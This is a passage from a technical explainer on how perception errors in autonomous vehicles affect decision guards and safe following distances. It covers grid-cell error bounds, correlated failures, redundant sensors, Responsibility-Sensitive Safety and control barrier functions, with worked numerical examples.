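Errors affect the two parts in opposite ways. "Necessary" needs only one detection, so the car overlooks the container only if the classifier misses it in every cell, but a single false alarm is enough to make the car swing out when nothing is there. In "safe", a single false alarm blocks the manoeuvre. If each of the 635 atoms gave a false alarm once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, an empty lane would pass the test only 53% of the time. The test would wrongly clear an occupied lane only if the classifier missed an oncoming car in every cell that the car fills and raised no false alarm anywhere else.

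Guards for other manoeuvres have the same form. For example, before a car mounts the kerb to let an ambulance through, the grid must show an emergency vehicle close behind, nobody on the footpath ahead and no obstacle on the way there. Visibility must also be good enough to rely on these percepts.

### From the error rate of a cell to that of a guard

Let m be one possible true state of all the atoms and l one possible pattern of percepts. If the guard is false in m, the probability of an error is the sum of P(l | m) over all patterns l that make the guard true. Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues prove that, whatever the traffic, the guard's false-positive rate lies between the smallest and the largest of these sums, so the upper bound is again the worst case over situations. Their proof uses the fact that, for positive b and d, (a + c)/(b + d) lies between a/b and c/d. It makes no assumption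 about how errors correlate, but it needs the probability of each complete pattern. With 15 cells there are 32,768 patterns for every true state, which is too many to measure.

They therefore add two assumptions. The first, the "Independent Labelling Assumption", is that errors in different atoms are independent once the true state is fixed. The second is that each atom's error rate stays within known limits, which depend on whether that atom is true but not on its neighbours. P(l | m) is then at most the product of the atoms' upper limits. Engineers can obtain such limits from recordings. *CODEI* (2025), a method for designing a robot's sensors and software together, estimates confidence intervals for false alarms and misses using features such as distance, orientation, object size and light.

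The same assumptions give rules for combining two parts of a guard, A and B, that depend on different atoms. Let t be the chance that the vehicle evaluates a part as true when it is actually true, and f the chance that it evaluates the part as true when it is actually false. "A or B" is false only when both parts are false, so its false-positive rate is f(A) + f(B) − f(A)·f(B). "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, so its detection rate is t(A)·t(B). "A and B" is false when either or both parts are false, so its false-positive rate is at most the largest of t(A)·f(B), f(A)·t(B) and f(A)·f(B).

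Suppose "necessary" has t = 0.99 and f = 0.05, and "safe" has t = 0.80 and f = 0.002. When the container is there and the lane is occupied, the guard comes out true with probability 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.002. When there is no container and the lane is free, it comes out true with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The bound for the whole guard is therefore 4%, but it comes from the second case, in which the car moves into an empty lane unnecessarily. Because this is a nuisance but hardly dangerous, it makes sense to give each situation its own limit.

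### Rewriting a guard with facts about the world

The rule for "or" shows a weakness of "necessary". Fränzle and Hein consider a grid of 15 cells directly in front of the car, three long and five wide, and ask whether a flat obstacle lies there. Each cell detects an obstacle with probability 0.85 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.2. On an empty road, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.965, so the guard is almost always wrong.

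A flat obstacle that fills fewer than six cells is irrelevant, because the car can steer around it within its lane or let it pass between the wheels. The number of cells that relevant obstacles actually fill is therefore either zero or at least six. This means "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are true in exactly the same real situations, as are the conditions for every threshold in between. Fränzle and Hein call such conditions W-equivalent, short for world equivalent. Their results differ on noisy percepts, because scattered false alarms seldom add up to six occupied cells.

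If errors are independent, the number of false alarms on an empty road follows a binomial distribution, and

P(at least k) = sum over i from k to 15 of C(15, i) · 0.2ⁱ · 0.8¹⁵⁻ⁱ,

where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i cells out of 15. With one obstacle that fills exactly six cells, the count is the sum of the detections in those six cells and the false alarms in the other nine.

| k | Empty road: at least k cells reported | One obstacle: at least k cells reported | One obstacle: fewer than k cells reported |
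|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.999998 | 0.0000015 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.834 | 0.166 |

As k rises from 1 to 6, the false-positive rate falls by a factor of 16, to less than a third of a single cell's rate, while the detection rate falls to 0.834, close to a single cell's 0.85. For k = 2 with one obstacle, the miss rate printed in the paper is 6 in 10,000, but the paper's formula yields 6 in 100,000.

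The same table can be used for a test of whether the oncoming lane is clear. The lane counts as clear if fewer than k cells report an object, so the last column gives the rate of false clearances, and one minus the second column gives the availability, the share of safe opportunities the planner uses. With k = 1 the planner almost never clears an occupied lane, but its availability is only 3.5%. With k = 6 its availability is 94%, but it pulls out in 17% of the cases where the lane is occupied. For a limit of 0.001 false clearances per decision, k = 3 is the best choice, with an availability of 40% and a false-clearance rate of 0.0009. A single cell misses an object at a rate of 0.15, more than 160 times as high.

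If the assumption about the world is wrong, the rewritten guard errs even with perfect percepts. For example, a motorcycle 0.7 metres wide and 2.1 metres long fills about three cells that are 0.7 metres square, so a lane test with k = 6 would never detect a lone motorcycle. For the oncoming lane, k therefore can't exceed the number of cells that the smallest relevant road user fills.

### Searching for the best version

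Counting cells is only one way to rewrite a guard. Engineers use the term "don't-cares" for patterns of percepts that can't occur in the true world. A rewritten guard can give any verdict on these patterns and still agree with the original in every true state. The optimisation program that Fränzle and Hein propose searches among these possible verdicts.

Their example has three atoms and the world fact that never exactly one of them is true. To give it a meaning, imagine three cells across the car's lane. If all are empty, the car has no reason to leave the lane. If two are occupied, there is an obstacle that it can pass, and if all three are, the road is blocked and it has to stop. The guard for passing then has this truth table:

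| Occupied cells | Patterns | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | false |
| one | 001, 010, 100 | free choice: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| two | 011, 101, 110 | true |
| three | 111 | false |

Each x is 1 if the planner passes on that pattern and 0 if it doesn't. Let G(m) be the probability that the guard comes out true when the true state is m. It is the sum over all patterns on which the planner passes:

G(m) = P(001 | m)·x₁ + P(010 | m)·x₂ + P(100 | m)·x₃ + P(011 | m) + P(101 | m) + P(110 | m).

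The probabilities are measured constants, so G(m) is linear in the three unknowns. The best guard is the solution of the following problem:

- maximise the smallest of G(011), G(101) and G(110),
- subject to G(000) ≤ θ and G(111) ≤ θ,
- with x₁, x₂ and x₃ each either 0 or 1.

This is an integer linear program (with one auxiliary variable for the smallest value), and standard software solves such programs routinely.

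The version in the printed paper contains several errors. Its definition of a false positive describes a guard that is true in reality and false on the percepts, which is a false negative. In its condition for the best guard, the constraint is tp ≤ θ but should be fp ≤ θ, so it limits the availability and not the risk. The paper also adds G(000) and G(111) into one false-positive rate, and the three availabilities into one true-positive rate. Rates for different true states don't add up to a probability, and the sum can exceed 1, so the program above has one constraint per unsafe situation instead. A shortened version for symmetrical cells also counts the free choices three times too often.

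Suppose that each cell has a detection probability of 0.99 and a false-alarm probability of 0.02, that errors are independent, and that θ is 0.05 per decision.

| One-cell patterns on which the planner passes | G(000) | G(111) | Sum | Lowest availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0294 | 0.0306 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.0204 | 0.0295 | 0.0499 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0296 | 0.0692 | 0.971 |
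| 3 | 0.0588 | 0.0297 | 0.0885 | 0.980 |

With one constraint per situation, the planner may pass when it sees two of the three patterns. The summed constraint permits passing for only one, which is more conservative but does not change the lowest availability. If θ were 0.02, the program would have no solution, because a blocked road looks like a passable obstacle in 2.9% of cases, regardless of how the planner responds to the one-cell patterns.

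The number of unknowns grows fast. In the 15-cell region, 4,943 patterns have between one and five occupied cells, and each is a free yes-or-no choice. Fränzle and Hein write that a full truth table becomes impractical well beyond 20 atoms, and "safe" alone has 635 atoms. They propose exploiting symmetry, which leaves only five choices in the 15-cell example if all cells have the same error rates and the planner treats patterns with equally many occupied cells alike. Real error rates grow with distance, so this simplification works at best within one band of distance.

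In 2024 Fränzle and Hein reported that a student project was implementing the method, but gave no experimental results. No published implementation or evaluation seems to have followed, so the evidence for the method consists of proofs and calculated examples.

### When cells err together

Fränzle and Hein expect errors in adjacent cells to depend on each other, but leave the analysis to future work. There are good reasons to doubt their expectation that the effects will be qualitatively similar. Many detectors draw a box around each object, and the grid then marks every cell inside the box as occupied. One phantom car therefore fills a dozen cells, and requiring six occupied cells instead of one does not filter it out. Misses also come in groups, since a van that hides an oncoming car hides all of the car's cells.

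Suppose engineers know only the false-alarm rate p of a single cell, and errors may correlate in any way. Let X be the number of false alarms among n cells. Its expected value is np whatever the correlation, because expected values always add. Whenever X is at least k, the ratio X/k is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. The probability that X reaches k can therefore be no greater than the expected value of X/k:

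P(X ≥ k) ≤ np/k.

For n = 15, p = 0.2 and k = 6 this gives 0.5, against 0.061 for independent errors.

A simple error pattern attains the bound, so the bound is not needlessly pessimistic. In half of all frames, no cell gives a false alarm. In the other half, exactly six cells do, and every group of six is equally likely. Each cell then gives a false alarm with probability ½ × 6/15 = 0.2, as measured, and the guard errs in half of all frames. Engineers who check the cells one at a time can't distinguish this detector from one with independent errors. In general, the pattern is that k randomly chosen cells give false alarms together with probability np/k, and no cells do otherwise, provided that np is not larger than k. Rüger (1978), in *Das maximale signifikanzniveau des Tests*, derived the smallest upper bound for a statistical procedure that rejects a hypothesis if at least k of n tests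 do so.

Since k can't exceed n, the bound never falls below p, and no rewriting avoids this limit. Suppose all 15 cells fail together in 20% of frames. The percepts then show a completely occupied region, which is a possible true state, so every W-equivalent guard must be true for it and errs in at least 20% of frames. Correlation can also help. If exactly three cells gave a false alarm in every frame, the guard with k = 6 would never err, but nobody can count on this without evidence.

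Confidence scores don't help much. A planner could use a graded rule, which requires one cell with a very high score, a second with a fairly high one, and so on. Let αᵢ be the chance that an empty cell reaches the score required of the i-th best cell. Hart and Weiss, in *Significance Levels for Multiple Tests*, proved that the worst-case false-positive rate of such a rule is the smallest of the values nαᵢ/i, and that some joint distribution attains it. The planner would therefore get the same guarantee, and detect more obstacles, by using only the step with the smallest value, which requires i cells to reach the i-th score.

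The loss is much larger for false clearances. With k = 1 and independent errors, the planner overlooked a six-cell obstacle with probability 0.0000015. If all six cells can fail together, this probability can reach 0.15, the miss rate of a single cell.

A small share of common-cause failures is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose each cell has a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects all 15 cells, such as low sun. If false alarms were independent, the probability of six or more at once would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The actual probability is at least 10⁻⁴, twenty billion times as high. Reliability engineers therefore look for common causes before they multiply failure rates.

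Fränzle and Hein add that the gain becomes exponentially better on a finer grid, which is true if the cells err independently. If each cell is split into four, the region has 60 cells, the obstacle fills 24, and the false-positive rate at k = 24 falls from 0.061 to about 0.0003. But the four small cells cover the same patch of wet asphalt, and if they always err together, the rate stays at 0.061. The worst case is still 60 × 0.2/24 = 0.5.

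Engineers can still use the bound np/k to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% whatever the correlation, by raising the detector's confidence threshold until p is at most 0.01 × 6/15 = 0.004. With k = 1, they would have to reduce p to 0.00067. The rewritten guard therefore tolerates a value of p six times as high, even in the worst case, though raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more obstacles.

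### Evidence about correlation

Tighter guarantees require knowing how the errors occur together. *Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence* (2025) points out that accurately calculating the probability of at least k events requires knowing the complete dependence between them. Partial knowledge gives a bound between the exact probability and the bound that assumes nothing about dependence.

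Pairs of cells are the easiest to measure, since 15 cells form only 105 pairs. Suppose recordings show that every pair is independent, so that two given cells raise a false alarm together in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of frames. Larger groups may still fail together. Let X be the number of false alarms in a frame. For whole numbers X, the expression (X − 2)(X − 3)/12 is never negative, and it is at least 1 when X ≥ 6, so its expected value is an upper bound on P(X ≥ 6). Here X has expected value 3 and X² has expected value 11.4, which gives a bound of (11.4 − 15 + 6)/12 = 0.2. This bound too is exact. A detector reaches it if it has six false alarms in 20% of frames, three in another 20% and two in the remaining 60%, and all groups of cells of the same size are equally likely to raise them.

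*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the general formula and proves that no smaller bound exists when all cells have the same rate.

| k | All errors independent | Every pair independent | Any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.947 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.367 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Real pairs will show some correlation. By the same formula, an average correlation of 0.05 between cells raises the bound for k = 6 from 0.2 to 0.30, and one of 0.1 raises it to 0.39. At a correlation of about 0.2, the bound reaches 0.5 and measuring pairs no longer tightens it.

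Larger groups can give tighter bounds. Six false alarms contain 20 groups of three, so P(X ≥ 6) is at most the expected number of groups of three that fail together, divided by 20. If the 455 groups of three failed together no more often than independence predicts, the bound would be 0.18. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) sharpens inequalities of this kind by using the joint probability of each individual group instead of the total. Each of these joint probabilities is small, so estimating it takes many recordings.

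Some of the correlation between errors disappears when engineers separate the conditions that cause it. Suppose 15 cells err independently within each lighting condition, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 in bright light and 0.3 in the dark, and half of the recordings come from each. The chance of six or more false alarms is 0.002 in bright light and 0.28 in the dark. The overall chance is 0.14, more than twice the 0.061 calculated from the average rate of 0.2. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports a related effect for TaxiNet, a neural network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. In the nominal case, the probability of an error was only 3% when the light stayed bright. The paper notes that the dependence on light would have gone undetected without separate error models for bright and dark conditions. The integer program therefore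 needs separate constraints for day and night, each with its own error rates.

### Measuring the whole guard

Engineers can also measure the decision directly. They replay recorded drives, evaluate the guard on the recorded percepts and compare its verdict with the truth, established afterwards. The result then includes the effect of any correlation between cells. Suppose the guard with k = 6 is true in 140 of 1,000 independent recordings of an empty road, when about 61 would be expected if the cells were independent. The measured rate is 0.14, and its upper limit with 95% confidence is about 0.16. If the engineers try all six values of k on the same recordings and keep the best, they have to divide the 5% chance of error among the six limits or test their choice on fresh recordings.

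The decision can depend on more than a single frame. Salay and colleagues define "misperception patterns" that describe whole drives. One such pattern covers all drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the time steps.

Testing the guard directly takes far more data than testing its cells. A few hundred recordings are enough to estimate that a cell misses an object 10% of the time, and if six such cells are independent, the probability that they all miss it is one in a million. To show the same rate for the guard directly, the engineers need about 3 million independent encounters without an error. The assumption of independence replaces nearly all of this testing, so a safety case that relies on it should justify it.

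Simulated errors could supplement the recordings. *EMPERROR*, a generative model from researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, imitates the errors of a given object detector to test self-driving planners. A model like this could show which guards fail when several cells err together. But it can't be used to certify an error rate unless somebody has checked against recordings that its simulated errors occur together as often as real ones.

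### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can offer the same kind of gain as a second cell. Suppose the camera misses an oncoming car in 1% of encounters and the LiDAR in 2%, and the planner pulls out only if both report a clear lane. If the misses are independent, the rate of false clearances is 0.02%. If the errors may correlate in any way, the rate can be as high as 1%, because the LiDAR might miss every car that the camera misses. Under this rule, the second sensor can't increase the risk, but its false alarms reduce availability.

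A majority vote can do worse than a single sensor. If three sensors each miss a car in 1% of encounters and their misses are independent, two or more miss it together in 0.03% of encounters. In the worst case, the rate is np/k = 3 × 0.01/2 = 1.5%, where n is the number of sensors, p is each sensor's miss rate and k is the number of misses that makes the vote fail. This happens when exactly two sensors, chosen at random, miss the car in 1.5% of encounters and no sensor misses it in the rest.

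Camera and LiDAR work on different physical principles, which makes shared failures less likely, but dense fog weakens both signals and a parked van blocks both views. Cao and colleagues showed that distance is another cause of shared failures. They counted the objects that both detectors missed, so a planner with the same detectors could use the measured joint miss rates without assuming that the detectors fail independently.

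*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor for a car that runs separate perception systems on camera and LiDAR data. Its evaluation was qualitative and used a model car in a laboratory, so it did not measure how often both systems fail together. For the sensors above, about 300 encounters without a miss would support the 1% rate with 95% confidence, and about 150 would support the 2% rate. To support the 0.02% rate for the pair, engineers would need 15,000 encounters with an occupied lane and no case in which both sensors missed the car.

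## Worst-case safe distances when measurements are wrong

Once a detector has found another car, the planner must still allow for errors in the measured distance and speed, and for whatever the other driver does next. It can cover both with one calculation, which starts from the least favourable position and speed consistent with the measurement. From there, the planner works out everything the other driver could do within stated limits and keeps a safe distance in every case.

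### Every position another driver could reach

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time without exceeding limits on speed and acceleration. Suppose an oncoming car drives at 15 metres per second, and the planner assumes that it accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at most 8 m/s². After 4 seconds the car has covered at least 14 metres, if it brakes to a stop at once, and at most 15 × 4 + ½ × 2 × 4² = 76 metres, if it accelerates throughout. The reachable set is the 62-metre stretch of lane between these two positions. An autonomous vehicle that passes the container at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in the same time, so the oncoming car has to be at least 116 metres away at the start, compared with 100 metres if it kept a constant speed.

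Measurement errors enlarge the set. If the oncoming car may be 3 metres closer than measured and 1 metre per second faster, the planner adds 3 metres for the position and 4 metres for the speed, which raises the required distance from 116 to 123 metres. The planner can shrink the set by assuming stricter limits. If it assumes that nobody exceeds 15 metres per second on this street, the required distance before measurement errors falls from 116 to 100 metres, but the guarantee fails if a driver exceeds that speed to get past the container first.

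*An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) presents a framework that verifies each planned trajectory during the drive, because there are too many traffic scenarios to verify in advance, even if they are grouped into clusters. The framework accounts for uncertain measurements, the future behaviour of other road users and disturbances that act on the vehicle, and it always provides a safe plan. A plan can be the next half second of driving followed by a stop in the vehicle's own lane. The vehicle drives the first part while the planner looks for a new plan. If no new plan passes the check, the vehicle carries out the stop from the old plan, which is still safe as long as everyone has stayed within the assumed limits. Pek and colleagues demonstrated the framework on highway and urban scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark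 suite for motion planners.

The vehicle must stop where it can remain, for example behind the container rather than in the oncoming lane. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) call a manoeuvre a "backup policy" if it leads to a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Such a set can be hard to construct while the surroundings keep changing, so their method also accepts manoeuvres that don't lead to one. It simulates several candidates in parallel over a limited time, which takes only milliseconds, but it then guarantees safety only for that time. Kim and colleagues assume that the perceived free area is a conservative estimate, and they note that a newly detected obstacle can invalidate an area that earlier looked safe.

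### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within reasonable limits. The car may still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

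For one car following another, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as the limit allows. The follower notices nothing during its response time ρ, accelerates by up to a in the meantime, and then brakes by only b. Let v be the follower's speed, w the leader's speed and B the leader's hardest braking. By the time the follower stops, it has covered v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² during the response time and (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) while braking. The leader has covered w²/(2B). The gap at the start must be at least the difference:

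d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the follower accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then brakes at b = 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The leader brakes at B = 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed, which agrees with the "Two Second Rule" that Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* mentions as a rule of thumb for human drivers.

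If the gap falls below d, the follower has to brake at a rate of at least b after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A collision can only happen after the gap has fallen below d. When the gap first reaches d, it is still just long enough for the worst case, so a follower that responds this way stops in time.

| What differs from the example | Required gap (metres) |
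|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 |
| The leader drives at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45.1 |
| The leader can brake by 10 m/s², not 8 | 45.4 |
| The response takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 56.5 |
| The follower brakes by only 3 m/s², not 4 | 58.8 |
| The planner treats the leader as stationary | 65.4 |

A range error of 1 metre adds 1 metre to the required gap. An error of 1 metre per second in the leader's speed adds about 2.5 metres, because a slower leader stops in a shorter distance. Suppose the planner measures the leader's speed as 20 metres per second when it is 18, and measures the gap as 1 metre longer than it is. The planner should then keep a measured gap of 46.1 metres. If it keeps 40.4 metres and the worst case occurs, the follower hits the stationary leader at 6.8 metres per second, or 24 km/h.

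Late perception adds more to the safe distance than inaccurate perception, since half a second of extra response time adds 16 metres. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated scenes in which a parked ambulance blocked part of the view. In heavy rain, detection came late and with much lower confidence, and the paper classes the resulting driving condition as unsafe.

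The braking limits are assumptions about other people's cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because a very high B is safe but makes everyone drive as if the car in front were standing still. The formula's proof also assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the RSS distance can be too short when the follower has the better brakes. With B = 4 and b = 8 in the example, RSS requires no gap. But the leader is already slowing down during the follower's response time, so the cars come 1.9 metres closer before the follower's stronger braking separates them again. In one of the paper's examples, with the leader at 18 metres per second and the follower at 15, the RSS distance is too short for response times between about 0.45 and 1.3 seconds.

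Under RSS, the planner must expect a road user at any position the sensors cannot see, except one that could only get there by driving unreasonably fast or breaking the RSS rules. Without these exceptions, a car could never pull out of a side street when a building blocks its view. RSS also limits how far it assumes pedestrians can move. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, a standing pedestrian can cover 0.5 metres. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the RSS paper gives roughly 15 metres, but its parameters yield about 5.

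To avoid missing a car in plain view, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They aim for 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour of driving and consider about 10⁵ hours of recorded data sufficient. If a subsystem has no failures in 10⁵ hours, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If two such subsystems fail independently, their joint failure rate is at most the square of that, about 10⁻⁹. But if even one failure in 1,000 has a cause common to both, the joint rate can reach 3 × 10⁻⁸, 30 times the target.

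### Assuming a largest error

The simplest protection against measurement errors is to put the worst-case values into the RSS formula, as in the increase from 40.4 to 46.1 metres. Engineers then need to know only the largest possible error, not how often errors of each size occur. However, this adds 5.7 metres to the required gap behind every leading vehicle, including the great majority that the sensors measure correctly.

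Control barrier functions extend this idea to systems with more complicated motion. A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive if the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative if it is unsafe. The controller has to choose its inputs so that

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

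For car following, let h = d − 2v, where d is now the actual gap. A state is then safe if the follower keeps two seconds of distance. The gap changes at the rate w − v, and the follower's speed changes by its acceleration u, so dh/dt = w − v − 2u. With γ = 0.5, the condition becomes

w − v − 2u + 0.5·(d − 2v) ≥ 0.

When both cars drive at 20 m/s and the gap is 50 metres, the follower may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 40 metres it may only hold its speed.

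Suppose the true gap is up to 1 metre shorter than measured and the leader is up to 2 metres per second slower. The left side of the condition can then be 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 lower than the planner calculates, so the follower may hold its speed only if the measured gap is at least 45 metres.

With more complicated dynamics, it can be difficult to search all states that fit a measurement. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the search with Lipschitz constants, which state how much a function can change at most when the state changes by one unit. They split the condition into the part of dh/dt that doesn't depend on the input, the part that the input multiplies, and the γh term. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the respective constants and the estimated state is at most ε away from the true one, the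 planner checks the condition at the estimated state and demands an additional margin of

ε·(L₁ + L₃ + L₂·|u|).

Each part of the condition differs by at most its constant times ε between the estimated and the true state. An acceleration that satisfies the stricter condition at the estimated state therefore also satisfies the original condition at any true state within ε of the estimate. Given the driving software's proposed acceleration, solving a small optimisation problem gives the closest one that satisfies the stricter condition.

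In the example, ε is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and the constants are L₁ = 1.41, L₂ = 0 and L₃ = 1.12. The margin is 5.7, so the follower may hold its speed only at a distance of 51.3 metres or more. The general method requires 6 metres more than working out the worst case directly, because its constants also cover errors in the follower's own speed, which this car measures exactly, and because it adds up worst cases that don't occur together.

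The theorem depends on conditions that a car on the road may not meet. It sets no limit on the input. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop, a follower that starts 40 metres behind has to brake at up to 5.7 m/s² under the two-second rule, and a car that can manage only 4 m/s² drops below the safe distance. The barrier function for a real car therefore has to include its braking ability, as the RSS distance does. Engineers often add a variable that relaxes the barrier condition, at a penalty, when no input satisfies it, and the proof doesn't cover those moments. Dean and colleagues, who tested the method on a simulated Segway, also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely. A camera image may not, because a parked van can look the same whether or not a motorcycle is behind it.

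A single error bound for all conditions has to be large enough for the worst of them. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) shows a robot that cannot get through a gap because a fixed margin around the obstacles closes it, although a collision-free path exists. The paper's method uses an error bound that shrinks where perception is good, and calculates the Lipschitz constants separately for small regions. In simulation this reduced conservatism by up to 68.5% compared with the method of Dean and colleagues. The bound must still never be smaller than the true error. To get through tight places, the robot also ignores the most extreme values of the constants and slows down, and the worst-case guarantee does not apply while it does so. Even without this step, the constants can be too small, because they are estimated from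 sampled pairs of points that may miss the steepest slope.

When an error exceeds the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds, and nothing signals this. Suppose the RSS planner keeps its 46.1 metres, but the true gap is 45.1 and the leader drives at 15 metres per second, below the planner's assumed minimum of 18. The required gap is then 51.3 metres, and in the worst case the follower hits the leader at 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. In that case, the leader brakes as hard as possible, while the follower accelerates until it reacts and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If the follower instead holds its speed until it reacts and then brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of 20.9 metres is enough. The other pessimistic assumptions often compensate for an excessive error, but the theorem doesn't show how often.

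### Limiting the probability that the distance is too short

A safety envelope is the area that a vehicle must keep free, for example the RSS distance. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) set a limit on the probability that the vehicle's envelope is smaller than the one a planner with perfect perception would use. They calculate the vehicle's envelope with an iterative worst-case analysis.

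For example, suppose the planner measures the leader's speed as 20 metres per second, and the true speed is 20 with a probability of 95%, 18 with 4.5% and 16 with 0.5%. The RSS distances are 40.4, 45.1 and 49.4 metres respectively. The planner starts with the longest distance and drops it if its probability is within the risk limit θ, then tries the next longest.

| Risk limit θ per decision | Applied distance (metres) | Probability that it is too short |
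|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.4 | 0 |
| 1% | 45.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 40.4 | 5% |

Accepting a risk of 1% instead of 0.1% shortens the following distance by 4.3 metres, but the planner then has to know the probability of each possible speed, not only the lowest possible speed. If fog raises the share of leaders at 16 metres per second from 0.5% to 10%, the distance of 45.1 metres is too short in 10% of decisions, ten times the limit. The limit θ applies to the probability of violating the safety envelope by following too closely. The collision risk is much lower than θ, because a collision also requires the leader to brake hard at that moment.

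Bernhard and colleagues compared their method with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. They report that they could adjust the balance between safety and performance through the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. Their evidence doesn't extend to real traffic.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes a related extension of RSS called PURSS, which combines a worst case with a probability. The planner receives a set of possible traffic situations and the perception system's confidence that the true one is among them. If the planner permits only actions that are safe in every situation in the set, an action can be unsafe only when the true situation is not in the set. With a confidence of 99%, the permitted actions are therefore safe with a probability of at least 99%. This holds only if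 the confidence is correct, which engineers have to check against recordings.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A car that uses the perception contracts of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* acts on the riskiest state consistent with its current percept. Suppose the percept gives a gap of 46 metres and a lead vehicle speed of 20 metres per second, and the contract allows gaps from 45 to 47 metres and speeds from 18 to 22 metres per second. The riskiest state is a gap of 45 metres and a lead vehicle speed of 18 metres per second. RSS requires a gap of 45.1 metres in that state, so the car brakes. A fixed maximum error would give the same result here, but the contract's set of possible states can be narrow in clear weather and wide in fog.

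The paper's theorem makes three assumptions:

- With perfect perception, the controller always keeps the car inside a chosen set of safe states.
- The true state is always in the set that belongs to the percept.
- A control command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps every less risky state safe.

The controller computes a command that keeps the riskiest state in the set safe. The true state is also in the set and is no riskier, so the same command keeps it safe.

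The third assumption is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for a nearby car ahead is also enough for a distant one. It is implausible for steering if risk is measured as distance from the lane centre, because a car near the left edge is as risky as one near the right edge but needs the opposite steering command. If a percept leaves both positions possible, no single correction is safe.

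The experiments used the CARLA simulator, where a car followed another one guided by an object detector, YOLOv8n, and a lane detector, LaneNet. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car finished all 54 safely, but with the two detectors it finished only the nine in clear weather. In the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The fog and rain were deliberately extreme, so these counts don't describe ordinary driving.

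To learn the sets of possible states, the researchers collected about 5,000 pairs of percepts and true states in three hours of simulated driving. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose random weights give a range of answers for the same percept. With this correction, the car finished 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safely. It took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. The paper measures this extra time but not how much more following distance the car needed.

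The second assumption failed in the 12 remaining scenarios, where the logs showed true states outside the sets that the network had produced. In separate tests, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three steering controllers and none with another, although all three used the same detectors and network, so whether an error leads to a crash evidently depends on the controller too. The correction cannot detect such a failure while driving because it has no access to the true state, and it steers by the riskiest state in a set that may not contain the true one.

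## Safety margins from a known mean and variance

Engineers can measure how large a perception system's errors usually are, but they can rarely guarantee a maximum error. The mean is the average error, and the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance of an error from the mean. A planner can use these two numbers to calculate a safety margin that holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

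### The chance constraint

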